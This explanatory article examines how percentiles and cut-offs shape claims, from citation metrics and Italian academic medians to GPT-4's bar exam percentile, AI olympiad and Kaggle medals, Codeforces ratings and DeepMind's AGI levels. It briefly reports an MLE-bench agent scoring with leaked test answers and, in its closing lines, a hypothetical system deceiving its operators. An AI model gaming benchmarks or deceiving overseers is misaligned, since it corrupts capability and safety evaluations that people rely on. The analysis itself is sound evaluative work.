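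In an earlier study, Pislyakov and a co-author found 927 highly cited papers by Russian researchers when each country got full credit for a paper, but only about a third as many when countries shared the credit. Pislyakov concludes that a share of highly cited papers below 1% reliably shows that a country is falling behind the world, but that a higher share often doesn't prove it is ahead.

### Nine thousand more journals

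In 2023 and 2024, Clarivate changed both the impact factor and the group of journals it ranks. Until then, only journals in Web of Science's science and social science indexes got an impact factor. In July 2022 Clarivate announced that it would add the arts and humanities index and the Emerging Sources Citation Index, which contains journals that have passed its quality checks but not its tests of citation impact. *The End of Journal Impact Factor Purgatory and Numbers to the Thousandths* (Cochran, 2022), published in The Scholarly Kitchen, gives the company's estimate that over 7,600 emerging-source journals and over 1,300 arts and humanities journals would receive an impact factor. Clarivate also planned to show impact factors to one decimal place instead of three. Both changes took effect in the 2023 release (Clarivate, 2023).

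Dropping two decimals creates ties because journals in the middle of a category are often only hundredths or thousandths apart. Clarivate's *A primer on ties in the JCR* (2023) explains that tied journals all take the best rank in their group. If two journals tie for third place, both are third and the next is fifth. A tie across the line between Q1 and Q2 therefore moves the lower journals into Q1, so rounding can enlarge Q1 but never shrink it.

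Clarivate tried the new rounding on two categories from the 2021 data. The history category had 48 journals, none of them tied, with twelve in each quartile. After rounding, 31 of the journals were tied. Q1 and Q3 grew to fourteen journals each, while Q2 and Q4 shrank to ten, so the "top 25%" now contained 29% of the journals. In entomology, a category about twice as large, the number of tied journals rose from 4 to 83, but two quartiles stayed the same size and the other two changed by one journal each. A tie changes the size of a quartile only if it crosses one of the three dividing lines.

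The new journals did not enter the rankings immediately. In 2022 Clarivate told Cochran that it had no plans for combined rankings of old and new journals. It reversed this in *Mapping the path to future changes in the Journal Citation Reports* (2023), announcing that from 2024 each of the 254 categories would have a single ranking covering all four indexes. Psychiatry, for example, previously had separate rankings for science and social science journals. Clarivate staggered the changes so that users could see the effect of each one separately, and warned that the additions would alter quartiles again.

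Adding low-impact journals to a category probably has the same effect as adding papers that almost nobody cites to a citation database. If a category of 100 journals gains 60 with low impact factors, Q1 grows from 25 journals to 40, and the extra 15 places go to journals that were in Q2.

The share of papers in Q1 can also rise. Suppose the original journals published 1,000 papers, divided between the quartiles as in the four-journal example, and journals within each quartile were the same size. The 15 promoted journals then have 150 papers between them. If the new journals publish two papers each, Q1's share rises from 50% to 58%. Real categories will have changed less neatly, because some of the new journals have high impact factors. Cochran knew of several in the emerging-sources index that would have ranked in the top half of their category.

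### Italy's medians for professors

A 2010 law has required anyone who wants to become a professor at an Italian state university to first obtain a national qualification. In the first rounds, from 2012, the government used medians to screen candidates. ANVUR, the national agency for evaluating universities and research, calculated these medians from the publications of serving professors. Candidates were compared with professors in their field who already held the rank they sought, either full or associate.

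In the sciences, the three indicators were the number of journal articles in the past ten years, total citations, and the h-index, which is the largest number *h* such that the person has *h* papers with at least *h* citations each. ANVUR corrected citations and the h-index for "academic age", the time since a person's first publication, so that younger candidates were not at a disadvantage. A minor paper from student days could therefore lower someone's results. Candidates had to exceed the median on at least two of the three indicators. In the humanities and most social sciences, the indicators were the numbers of books, of articles and chapters, and of articles in leading journals, and exceeding one median was enough. A committee then assessed the candidates' work.

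Between 25% and 75% of serving professors would have passed their own science test, depending on how their results on the three indicators overlap. Leaving ties aside, half of them exceed each median, so on average a professor exceeds 1.5 of the three. If the same people lead on every indicator, half exceed all three medians and half exceed none, so 50% pass. The pass rate is also 50% if the indicators are unrelated. It rises to 75% if three-quarters of professors exceed exactly two medians each and the rest exceed none, and falls to 25% if a quarter exceed all three and everyone else exceeds one.

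The humanities test was easier. At least half of serving professors would pass it, and 87.5% would if the indicators were unrelated. Ties could reduce these shares, because a candidate had to exceed the median, not just equal it. If 30% of the professors in a field have written no books in the period, 45% have written one and 25% have written more, the median is one book and only 25% exceed it.

None of these figures is the pass rate among candidates, who were a different group. An associate professor applying for promotion might well have published more in the past ten years than an older full professor. The medians would also rise over time if the ministry kept recalculating them and universities hired mainly people above them. Suppose a field has 100 professors and appoints 20 more, all above the old median on an indicator and otherwise similar to the existing professors above it. Of the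 120, 70 are now above the old median. The new median has 60 above it, so only about 43 of the original 100 would exceed it.

Two of the three science indicators depended on citations, which researchers can increase by citing themselves. Seeber, Cattaneo and colleagues (2019), in *Self-citations as strategic response to the use of metrics for career decisions*, found a strong increase in self-citation after the reform among the Italian scientists who had most to gain, including those in junior posts and those with few citations. Baccini, De Nicolao and Petrovich (2019), in *Citation gaming induced by bibliometric evaluation*, compared Italy with other large research nations between 2000 and 2016. They found that the share of citations to Italian papers that came from Italy rose to become the highest in the group, and they attribute this to strategic self-citation and to groups of colleagues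 who cite one another. A comparison of countries cannot rule out every other cause, but the study of individual scientists supports the same explanation.

A reasonable defence of the median is that anyone with the data can check it and that it adapts to each field without a committee choosing a number. A single fixed score for all fields would favour the highly cited ones, as SciVal's shared cut score does. In Pislyakov's chapter, the median impact factor in 2018 was 3.49 for cell biology journals and 0.92 for mathematics journals. A mathematics journal with an impact factor of 3.49 would have ranked seventh out of 314.

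However, a threshold that adapts to the field also adapts to its weaknesses. Where serving professors had published little, the threshold was low, and where they had published a lot, a good candidate could fail. Comparing candidates with the median showed where they stood among current professors, not whether they were qualified for the job.

In 2016 a new decree replaced each field's medians with threshold values, which the ministry sets on ANVUR's advice. Candidates in both the humanities and the sciences must reach at least two of the three thresholds, and citations now count only if they fall within a fixed period of years. The wording no longer refers to a fraction of serving professors, so the ministry can raise or lower a threshold without making its description false.

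## GPT-4 and the top 10% of bar exam takers

When OpenAI launched its language model GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated US bar exam, the licensing test for lawyers, "with a score around the top 10% of test takers". The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the score as 298 out of 400 and the percentile as "~90th". OpenAI did not specify which test-takers it meant, and the percentile depends heavily on the comparison group.

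### Where the figure came from

The Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states use, takes twelve hours over two days. Half of the 400 points come from 200 multiple-choice questions. The rest come from six essays and two longer exercises in which candidates draft something like a legal memo from a file of documents. Most of these states set the pass mark between 260 and 270.

OpenAI's collaborators at the legal AI company Casetext and at CodeX, a Stanford research centre, ran the test. *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, 2024) describes their method and gives a final total of 297 points, one fewer than OpenAI's. GPT-4 scored 157 for multiple choice, 84 for the essays and 56 for the two exercises.

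OpenAI cited published score distributions for most of the other exams it gave GPT-4, and took some care over ties. For example, it reported the top grade in AP Biology, a US school exam, as "85th - 100th" because 15% of candidates get that grade. But Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found no distribution for the bar exam in OpenAI's references. The National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE), which writes the exam, does not publish percentiles for it.

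The likely source of the "top 10%" claim is a footnote in the March 2023 draft of Katz and Bommarito's paper, which put GPT-4 near the 90th percentile on a chart "from a recent exam administration". According to Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023), they used the February 2019 Illinois exam as their benchmark. Illinois published percentile charts for its own bar exam, which was similar but not identical to the Uniform Bar Exam, until it adopted the Uniform Bar Exam in July 2019. The February chart was therefore the last one.

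As the claim spread, the comparison group changed. Guinness World Records' *Highest AI score in the US Bar Exam* puts GPT-4 ahead of 90% of "the humans that have taken the test", which would include everyone who has ever taken it. In the NCBE magazine article *AI and the Bar Exam*, Oranje (2023) attributed the 90th percentile to the multiple-choice half alone.

### One score, four percentiles

Martínez, then a doctoral student at MIT, compared the same score with four groups.

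| Comparison group | Whole exam (298) | Multiple choice (158) | Written half (140) |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates, Illinois | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates, Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The first two rows come from official Illinois charts. The February 2019 chart puts a score of 290 at the 85th percentile and 300 at the 90th, so OpenAI's figure is a fair reading of it. But most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeaters. The median score on the February chart is about 264, compared with 282 in July. On the July 2018 chart, GPT-4's score is at the 68th percentile, so about 32% of candidates did at least as well.

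July candidates also include repeaters, who make up about 23% of the total nationally and average 16 points less than first-timers on the multiple-choice half. NCBE does not publish the distribution of first-timers' scores, so Martínez estimated it by assuming that the scores are normally distributed.

The mean came partly from official data. NCBE reports that first-timers average 143.8 on the multiple-choice half. Examiners scale the written half to have about the same mean and spread, so Martínez used 143.8 again and got a total of 287.6. For the spread, he took the pass mark and the first-timers' pass rate in New York, the state with the most candidates. On a bell curve, the share of people who fail determines *z*, the number of standard deviations between the mean *μ* and the pass mark *x*. The standard deviation is then

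*σ* = (*x* − *μ*) / *z*.

Martínez's results imply a standard deviation of about 35 points. GPT-4's score is therefore 0.3 standard deviations above the mean, which is the 62nd percentile.

This calculation combines a national mean with one state's pass rate, but a somewhat different spread would not change the result much. A standard deviation of 30 would give the 64th percentile, and one of 40 would give the 60th. The mean matters more, since an error of five points would move the result by about five percentile points. No plausible error would raise the result to the 90th percentile, which for this group is about 332 points.

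For the last row, Martínez removed everyone below 270, the most common pass mark. If F(x) is the share of first-timers who score below x, GPT-4's percentile among those who passed is

(F(298) − F(270)) / (1 − F(270)) = (0.62 − 0.31) / 0.69,

or about 45%. The abstract of the paper gives the 48th percentile, and news reports and later papers have used both numbers. In the paper's own conversion table, 48 belongs to a score of 300.

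The result also depends on the pass mark. By the same method, GPT-4 would be at the 51st percentile of test-takers who reach Alabama's pass mark of 260, and at the 42nd percentile of those who reach Arizona's 273.

Estimating GPT-4's percentile on the written half requires further assumptions. Martínez took the spread from NCBE's published July multiple-choice scores and assumed it was the same for first-time takers and for the written half. GPT-4's score of 140 is slightly below the mean of 143.8, which puts it at the 42nd percentile.

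The 15th percentile among passers is the weakest of these estimates. Martínez got it by removing everyone who scored below 135 on the written half, as if they had all failed the exam. But a candidate can make up for weak essays with strong multiple-choice answers, as GPT-4 did. Martínez calls the assumption implausible but expects the errors on the two halves to cancel out, which they may not. In a bell-curve model with a correlation of 0.7 between the halves, GPT-4's written work would still rank low, at about the 20th percentile of passers, and its multiple-choice percentile would hardly change.

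### How good were the essays?

All of these percentiles depend on the score of 298 being correct. Martínez also questioned the score itself, which is a separate problem from the choice of comparison group, and fixing one would not fix the other.

In 50 new runs, GPT-4 answered 75.6% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, almost the same as the 75.7% in the original study. Accuracy fell to 70.9% when the prompt simply asked the model to answer the question, which would rank at the 64th percentile of first-time test takers. It rose to 79.5%, or the 87th percentile, when the prompt included worked examples.

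The score for the written half is more doubtful. Two of the original researchers, a law professor and a practising attorney, graded GPT-4's answers together by comparing them with "representative good answers" that state examiners publish. They asked peers to check a selection, and the peers' grades were as high or higher. The average grade was 4.2 out of 6, or 70%, and the 140 points are 70% of the 200 available. A real exam would scale the grades against those of the other candidates, so the points for a 4.2 would depend on how well they wrote.

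Martínez objects that the graders did not report using a scoring guide, had no training in marking bar exams, and initially knew that they were marking a model's work. Official graders first practise on a shared set of 30 essays until they agree. It is also not known what scores the "good answers" received, though Maryland's examiners describe them as neither average nor necessarily perfect.

Katz and colleagues acknowledge that they could not reproduce the official marking process, but argue that they marked conservatively and that any error is unlikely to change their conclusion that GPT-4 passed. Martínez largely agrees, because the score is 28 points above the usual pass mark. Marking errors affect the percentile much more, however. If the written work deserved nine points fewer, GPT-4 would still pass, but its rank among first-timers would drop from the 62nd percentile to about the 52nd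 overall, and from the 42nd to the 24th on the written half.

### The original researchers' reply

Katz and Bommarito rejected Martínez's conclusion, telling Reuters in May 2023 that they stood by the 90th percentile. They considered that figure conservative because they had thrown out GPT-4's high essay scores and compared the model with candidates from before the Covid-19 pandemic, which they thought had set back law students' learning.

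Neither reason supports using February candidates. The July chart that Martínez used dates from 2018, so it also predates the pandemic. More generous essay marks could raise GPT-4's rank, but it would need 320 points, 22 more than it scored, to reach the 90th percentile on that chart. If all 22 came from the written half, its score there would have to rise from 140 to 162.

The stronger defence is that the footnote described its source accurately. It referred to one recent exam, and the February chart was the most recent one from Illinois. Katz and Bommarito also pointed out that their draft was mainly about the total score. The percentile became misleading when OpenAI repeated it without the date or the state.

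### Test-takers and lawyers

Taken literally, "test takers" means everyone who sits the exam in February or July, including repeaters. If three-quarters of a year's candidates sat in July, and Illinois was typical, GPT-4 would be at about the 73rd percentile for the year. Candidates who fail in July and retake the exam in February would be counted twice. Counting only first-timers avoids this, but it is narrower than OpenAI's wording.

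Many readers cared more about how GPT-4 compared with lawyers than with exam candidates. Illinois Tech's *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023), a press release from Katz's university, presented the result as proof that AI can do complex legal tasks "on par with or better than humans". People who passed the exam are a better comparison group for that claim, since those who fail usually cannot practise. Among those who passed, GPT-4 was slightly below the middle overall and near the bottom on written work, which Martínez considers closer to lawyers' daily work.

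Even this comparison has a problem, because candidates gain almost nothing by scoring above the pass mark. *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive* (Alexander, 2024) quotes Martínez's analogy with a military fitness test that requires a seven-minute mile. Someone who only needs seven minutes may not train to run faster, so their time doesn't show how fast they could run. Similarly, lawyers' bar exam scores may understate what they could do with more preparation, so GPT-4's rank among them may be too high.

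The exam is also a limited test of legal work. It covers general principles instead of any particular state's law, and answering multiple-choice questions isn't part of a lawyer's job. The two document exercises are more realistic, and GPT-4 averaged 4.2 out of 6 on them, which would be a passing grade in most states. That score is better evidence of whether the model can draft a memo than its rank in any group is. Testing whether it can do a lawyer's job would require a much wider range of that job's tasks.

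### Later models and other exams

More recent studies have tested models on legal exams in other countries, often without giving percentiles. *TW-LegalBench* (2026) compares models with the admission threshold for Taiwan's bar, which is both relative and fixed: candidates must rank in the top 33% and score more than 400 points. The study left out the Chinese essay and used a threshold of about 350 points for the legal subjects. Five models reached it, and the best three, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, came close to the average score of admitted candidates. None reached the threshold for judges and prosecutors. AI models graded the written answers, so the doubts about marking remain.

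A Thai study addressed one of those doubts by mixing eight models' essays with those of 42 students, without telling the graders which were which. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) reports that Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 20 out of 30, one point below the best student and well above the student median of 11.5. Five of the eight models scored at or below that median. With only 42 students, these raw scores are more informative than a percentile would be.

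Some researchers still use percentiles. *Bye-bye, Bluebook?* (2025) tested a model on the citation exams that US law students take to join the staff of a law review, a student-edited journal. It records the model's percentile at each school and the number of students who sat the exam. At the schools that supplied the full distribution of scores, the model consistently did worse than the students.

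By contrast, *LEXam* (2025), a collection of 340 law exams, tried comparing people with models on open-ended questions and concluded that the comparison was not appropriate. Students write short answers under time pressure, while models have no time limit. The AI graders' instructions were also designed for models' answers, and their marks agreed less well with human experts' marks when a person had written the answer. Using different instructions for people and models would have meant judging them by different standards, so they could not be placed on a single scale from which to calculate a percentile.

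## Contest medals and ratings given to AI models

AI companies also compare their models with people who enter contests. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading mathematics contest for school students. OpenAI's test of machine-learning engineering, MLE-bench, gives AI agents the medals they would have won on Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science competitions. Companies have converted models' ratings on Codeforces, a programming contest site, into percentiles.

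Contests have some advantages over the bar exam as a human baseline. Contestants are trying to beat one another, whereas bar candidates only need to pass. The organisers usually write new tasks, so a model tested straight away can't have memorised the answers. Kaggle and Codeforces mark entries by computer, which avoids the doubts about GPT-4's essay grades. But a medal or a rating is still a position in a group, and the fraction of the group that reaches it can change a lot.

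### Olympiad gold

Each country sends up to six students to the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), where they attempt six problems over two days for up to seven points each. *Analysis of IMO medal boundary choices* (Myers, 2026) quotes the medal rules. At most half of the contestants can get a medal, unless two-thirds of the Jury (the leaders of the national teams) vote to allow more. Gold, silver and bronze medals must be roughly in the ratio 1:2:3. If half of the contestants get medals, about one in twelve (8.3%) gets gold.

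The Jury ranks contestants by total score and has no tie-break, so everyone with the same score gets the same medal. The table shows how close the Jury has come to the target. The figures up to 2025 are from the official record, IMO's *Results*. For 2026, the medal counts are from Myers, the cut-off is from the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026), and the number of contestants is from the Mathematical Association of America's *Team USA Takes Second Place at 67th IMO* (2026).

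| Year | Contestants | Gold cut-off (out of 42) | Golds | Share with gold | Share with any medal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 619 | 24 | 52 | 8.4% | 48.9% |
| 2022 | 589 | 34 | 44 | 7.5% | 48.4% |
| 2023 | 618 | 32 | 54 | 8.7% | 50.8% |
| 2024 | 609 | 29 | 58 | 9.5% | 53.5% |
| 2025 | 630 | 35 | 72 | 11.4% | 51.0% |
| 2026 | 666 | 29 | 55 | 8.3% | 52.4% |

In 2025, 26 contestants scored more than 35 and another 46 scored exactly 35. The target was 52.5 gold medals, so the Jury had to choose between 26 (4.1% of contestants) and 72 (11.4%). It chose 72, which was closer to the target. The share with gold was the highest since 1981; between 2000 and 2024 it stayed between 6.8% and 9.6%. Myers tested several formulas for setting the cut-offs, and all of them gave 72 golds in 2025. The excess therefore came from the tie at 35, not from a generous Jury. In 2026 the scores happened to allow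 a share almost exactly on target.

Dawn (2025), a Pakistani newspaper, reported that the two AI systems each scored 35. They would have tied for 27th place with the 46 students on that score. Their percentile rank is 88.6 counting only lower scores, 95.9 counting equal scores as well, and 92.2 counting half of the equal scores. Under the fractional rule for tied papers, each contestant on 35 would have received 0.58 of a gold medal.

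Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that about 8% of contestants win gold. The rules aim for that share, but the share who won gold in that year's contest was more than a third higher. Readers also can't tell from the medal that the systems scored exactly at the cut-off, so one point less would have meant silver. It is more informative to report that both systems solved five of the six problems completely, for 35 points, which was also the most common score among the students.

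Medals are hard to compare between years. In 2024, two Google DeepMind systems working together scored 28 points, one short of gold. The same total would have comfortably won gold in 2021 but barely won silver in 2025. Point totals are no easier to compare, because the problems are harder in some years than in others. This is a good reason to set the cut-offs by rank, provided that the contestants are about equally strong each year.

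At the 2015 contest, someone suggested breaking ties by adding up the squares of each contestant's problem scores, which would favour complete solutions over partial ones. For example, two contestants could both have 35 points, but five complete solutions would give 5 × 49 = 245, while scores of 7, 7, 7, 6, 5 and 3 would give 217. The rule might not have helped much in 2025, since contestants who all solved five problems and got nothing for the sixth would still be tied. Myers notes that any such rule leaves some contestants with identical scores at the boundary.

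Even with a perfect tie-break, gold would mark the top 8% of contestants, not of young mathematicians in general. Countries choose their teams from their best students, so the whole group is exceptional. But each country can send only six, which keeps out many strong students from the strongest countries. The group also grows as more countries enter. The 2026 contest had 36 more contestants than in 2025, which raised the target by three golds. If the newcomers were weaker than average, the same performance would earn a slightly better medal.

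### Kaggle medals and the number of teams

Kaggle contestants build models that make predictions from data, such as identifying a disease in an image. A computer scores the predictions against hidden answers. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) lists Kaggle's medal thresholds, which depend on how many teams take part.

| Teams | Bronze or better | Silver or better | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
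| 0–99 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10% |
| 100–249 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10 teams |
| 250–999 | Top 100 teams | Top 50 teams | Top 10 teams, plus one for every 500 teams |
| 1,000 or more | Top 10% | Top 5% | Top 10 teams, plus one for every 500 teams |

As percentages, the thresholds work out as follows.

| Teams in the contest | Bronze or better | Silver or better | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40% | 20% | 10% |
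| 200 | 40% | 20% | 5% |
| 500 | 20% | 10% | 2.2% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 5% | 1.2% |
| 5,000 | 10% | 5% | 0.4% |

A team that finishes just inside the top 30% wins a bronze medal in a contest of 200 teams but nothing in a contest of 1,000. The share of teams that win gold varies even more, from one in ten to one in 250.

According to Chan and colleagues, the sliding scale is meant to make each medal reflect a similar level of achievement in any contest. Contests with 250 to 999 teams all award 100 medals, which makes sense if the extra teams in a bigger contest are mostly too weak to compete for one. Above 1,000 teams, the number of medals grows with the number of teams, which makes sense if the extra teams are as strong as the others. Whether either assumption holds probably depends on the contest.

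### How MLE-bench uses them

Chan and colleagues began with 5,673 completed Kaggle competitions, removed those that community members had organised, screened the remaining 586 by hand, and kept 75. An agent has 24 hours and one graphics processor for each competition, and the benchmark compares its score with the final human leaderboard. The main result is the percentage of attempts that earn any medal.

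The best agent in the original study used OpenAI's o1-preview model and won a medal in 16.9% of attempts. Leaving ties aside, a team picked at random has a 10% chance of a medal in a large contest and a 40% chance in a small one. So o1-preview's medal rate may have been no better than a randomly picked team's, depending on the sizes of the 75 contests.

The results for o1-preview were also unusually uneven. It beat the median human team in only 29.4% of attempts, compared with 50% for a team picked at random, partly because it failed to produce a valid entry in about 17% of them. It won gold in 9.4% of attempts, more often than silver and bronze combined, whereas a human field has far more bronze medallists than gold ones. Chan and colleagues note that o1-preview averaged seven golds and that a Kaggle Grandmaster needs five, but also that the data and grading differ from Kaggle's and that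 agents often have newer technology than the original contestants did.

Results also depend on which contests are chosen. The company Weco AI reported that its agent software, AIDE, beat more than half of human competitors on Kaggle. On MLE-bench, Chan and colleagues found that AIDE, using the models available at the time, would beat the median in only about 10% of contests. They conclude that the MLE-bench contests are harder than Weco AI's.

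### A different test from the one people took

Kaggle often keeps the test answers secret after a competition ends. In those cases, Chan and colleagues made a new test from the public training data, usually by setting aside 10% of it. The agent is therefore scored on a different test from the human competitors. The researchers checked that sample entries scored similarly on both tests, and they expect scores to be comparable, "especially on average".

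Individual medals are less certain. One competition, on finding structures in kidney images, had only eight training images, and the new test uses three of them. In three other competitions, the top human score differs very little from the median, according to the notes in OpenAI's *MLE-bench* code repository. A slightly easier test could lift an agent from the middle of one of these leaderboards to a gold medal.

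People and agents also worked under different conditions, and each had some advantages. People often had weeks or months for a competition, and could usually submit up to five entries a day and see how each one scored on part of the test. The agents could only check that their files were in the right format. But agents can use methods that didn't exist when people entered. Some of the competitions date from 2013, and the leaderboards are a frozen reference group, like the children on the growth charts. Beating a team from 2013 doesn't show that an agent would beat the same people if they had today's tools.

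Using old contests also loses the main advantage of a contest, which is that the tasks are new. Winners often publish their methods, and models may have been trained on them. To test for this, Chan and colleagues rewrote the descriptions to make the competitions harder to recognise. GPT-4o's medal rate was 8.4% with the new descriptions and 8.5% with the originals. The researchers also found no link between the model's familiarity with a competition and its performance. This is reasonable evidence that memory did not inflate GPT-4o's results, but weak evidence about later models.

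By February 2026 the scores on the public leaderboard were much higher. Disarray, an agent that combined several models, won medals in 77.8% of attempts, but its developers acknowledged that it had used leaked test answers. The best score without known leakage was 61.3%, which two agents shared. That is higher than a random team could expect even if every contest were small, so these two agents were clearly better than the average entrant. They ran mainly on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, a model from late 2025, and agents built on current models would probably do better.

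OpenAI lists four competitions in which the files given to the agent reveal test answers or make a near-perfect score easy. These are 5.3% of the 75 competitions, so removing their medals would still leave Disarray above 72%. OpenAI put off correcting the errors until a second version of the benchmark so that existing results stay comparable.

The medal rate also depends on the number of attempts. When Chan and colleagues gave o1-preview eight attempts at each competition and counted the best one, its medal rate rose from 16.9% to 34.1%. A medal rate therefore needs to be reported with the number of attempts as well as the list of competitions.

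### Medals as safety evidence

Chan and colleagues suggested that AI companies could use MLE-bench in their safety frameworks to measure whether models can do AI research on their own. In March 2026, OpenAI used it as one of three tests of whether GPT-5.4 Thinking had reached its "High" capability threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI defines that threshold as equivalent to a good mid-career research engineer, and concluded that the model was below it.

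For this purpose OpenAI used only 30 of the competitions and counted any medal as a success. It did not say what medal rate would correspond to a mid-career engineer. The medals were supporting evidence for a judgement about a job, and the threshold was not a percentile of Kaggle teams.

Even a high medal rate would not have shown that a model can do real AI research, because Kaggle competitions come with a clear problem, clean data and a fixed measure of success. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that real AI research often includes working out the problem and choosing the data. A low rate is more useful, because a model that struggles with well-defined problems is unlikely to manage vaguer ones.

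In July 2026 OpenAI replaced the test with MLE-Bench Revised, which has 72 problems. OpenAI kept the most informative of the old competitions and added new ones from 2025 and 2026, whose solutions a model is less likely to have seen. It also replaced medals with percentile ranks. OpenAI has an AI system with extra computing time produce a set of good solutions, and ranks each model's solution against them. A result at the 50th percentile now means that the model's solution is better than half of these AI solutions, and doesn't show how many people the model would beat.

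### Codeforces ratings as percentiles

Codeforces runs frequent programming contests and rates contestants much as chess federations rate players. Contestants gain points when they finish higher than their ratings predict and lose points when they finish lower. A company can estimate a model's rating by running it on past contests, but it needs human contestants' ratings to convert that estimate into a percentile.

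The site's data service offers two such lists. One includes everyone who has ever entered a rated contest, including many people who tried the site once and left. The other includes only "active" users, meaning those who entered a rated contest in the past month. This second list changes constantly, so the same rating can have a different percentile from one month to the next.

Published results for GPT-4o show that the choice of comparison group matters. In September 2024, OpenAI gave the model a rating of 808 and put it at the 11th percentile. In January 2025, DeepSeek gave it a lower rating, 759, but a higher percentile, 23.6. The ratings could differ because the companies used different contests. But a lower rating can't have a higher percentile within the same group at the same time, so the companies must have used different groups or the same group at different times.

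At higher ratings, OpenAI's and DeepSeek's figures nearly matched. OpenAI put a rating of 1,807 at the 93rd percentile, and DeepSeek put 1,820 at 93.4. Newcomers may explain why the figures differ at low ratings. Since 2020, new accounts have started with a displayed rating of 0 and received bonus points over their first six contests. Many low ratings therefore belong to people who have entered only once or twice, and a list that leaves them out will have far fewer people below 800.

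Contestants who secretly use AI could distort the percentiles further. In September 2024 the site's founder, Mike Mirzayanov, banned the use of AI to solve contest problems, but still allowed it for translating them and for minor code completion. The temptation to cheat has grown since then. OpenAI rated its o3 model at about 2,700, higher than almost everyone on the site, and anyone could pay to use it from April 2025.

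If 2,000 of 20,000 active contestants have ratings above 1,900, then 1,900 is the 90th percentile. If 1,000 lower-rated contestants then start using AI and climb past 1,900, it becomes the 85th percentile. Honest contestants also lose points, because they now finish behind people they used to beat. A model whose 1,900 rating comes from older contests would then rank too low among people who work alone.

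This effect is hard to measure, because Codeforces can see the code that a contestant submits but not always how they wrote it. A company could avoid the problem by using ratings from before models were good enough to help contestants, though the percentile would then compare its model with contestants from that time.

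## Google DeepMind's percentile levels of general intelligence

Bar exams and programming contests compare a model with people on one kind of task. Researchers at Google DeepMind have also used percentiles to define levels of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of mental tasks that people can. Such a definition needs a comparison group for every skill and a rule for combining the results. The choice of groups and rule affects how many people a system at a given level would outperform.

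### The levels

*Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024) rates AI systems on performance, which is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality, which is the range of tasks on which it reaches that level. The paper first appeared in November 2023 and was last revised in September 2025.

| Level | Performance required | Examples of systems with a narrow task |
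|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 |
| 4: Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo |
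| 5: Superhuman | Better than 100% of humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish |

A general system gets the highest level it reaches on most tasks, so a "Competent AGI" could be Expert or Superhuman at some of them. In 2023 Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT and its rivals "Emerging AGI", with Competent performance on a few tasks such as short essays and simple coding. The 2025 revision kept those ratings, which describe models that are now very old.

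The levels cover very unequal ranges of ability. The Exceptional level starts at the best 1% of skilled adults and ends just short of the best person alive. It includes Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. It also includes any program that plays better than 99% of chess players, though most of those players would lose badly to Kasparov.

Testing a system against a sample of people cannot prove that it is better than everyone. If a system only just beats the best person in a random sample of 1,000 skilled adults, then on average about one in 1,000 of all skilled adults would still beat it. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by Google DeepMind researchers, instead describes superintelligence as a system more capable than large organisations of people. This is a much higher standard, because an organisation can do things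 that none of its members could do alone.

### Who counts as skilled

The percentiles refer to adults "who possess the relevant skill". For example, Morris and colleagues would compare a system's English writing only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. This stops a system from scoring well just because most people have never learned the skill.

The levels do not define how much skill a person needs to be counted in the comparison group. Suppose that 1,000 people can write code, and the best 200 of them do it for a living. The 100th-best person is at the 90th percentile of everyone who can code, but only at the 50th percentile of the professionals. A system that matches this person is Expert relative to everyone who can code, but Competent relative to the professionals.

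Morris and colleagues do not always use their own comparison group. They estimate that the image generator DALL-E 2 is Expert because its pictures are better than "most people are able to draw". That compares it with people in general, many of whom can barely draw, and "most" means only more than half. Under the definition in the table, an Expert system has to match the top 10% of people who can draw. DALL-E 2 may do so, but beating most people is not evidence that it does.

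### How many tasks

A Competent AGI must reach the 50th percentile on "most cognitive tasks". Morris and colleagues don't specify what share of tasks counts as "most". They write that a system could have the level "for practical purposes" if it passes the majority of a future benchmark, but also that the required share will probably be very high, though not 100%. On a benchmark of 1,000 tasks, a majority could mean 501 and a very high share could mean 950. They also leave open whether some tasks, such as learning a new skill, should be compulsory.

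Even if the number of tasks were fixed, no group of people would have half its members at the level of a Competent AGI. Half of all programmers reach the median for programming, and half of all translators reach it for translation, but few people can do both jobs. If the benchmark includes many specialist tasks, probably nobody could reach the median of the skilled group on most of them. The percentile describes the quality of the work on each task, which helps an employer judge whether a system can replace a typical specialist. It doesn't mean that the system's overall ability equals that of a typical adult.

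### Links to risk

Morris and colleagues associate each level with different risks. Below Expert AGI, they expect most risks to come from what people do with AI, whether by accident or on purpose. At Expert AGI, they expect fewer mistakes but more job losses, as AI becomes good enough to replace workers in more industries. They think the most extreme risks are most likely to emerge at the two highest levels, where a system might deceive its operators to achieve a badly specified goal.

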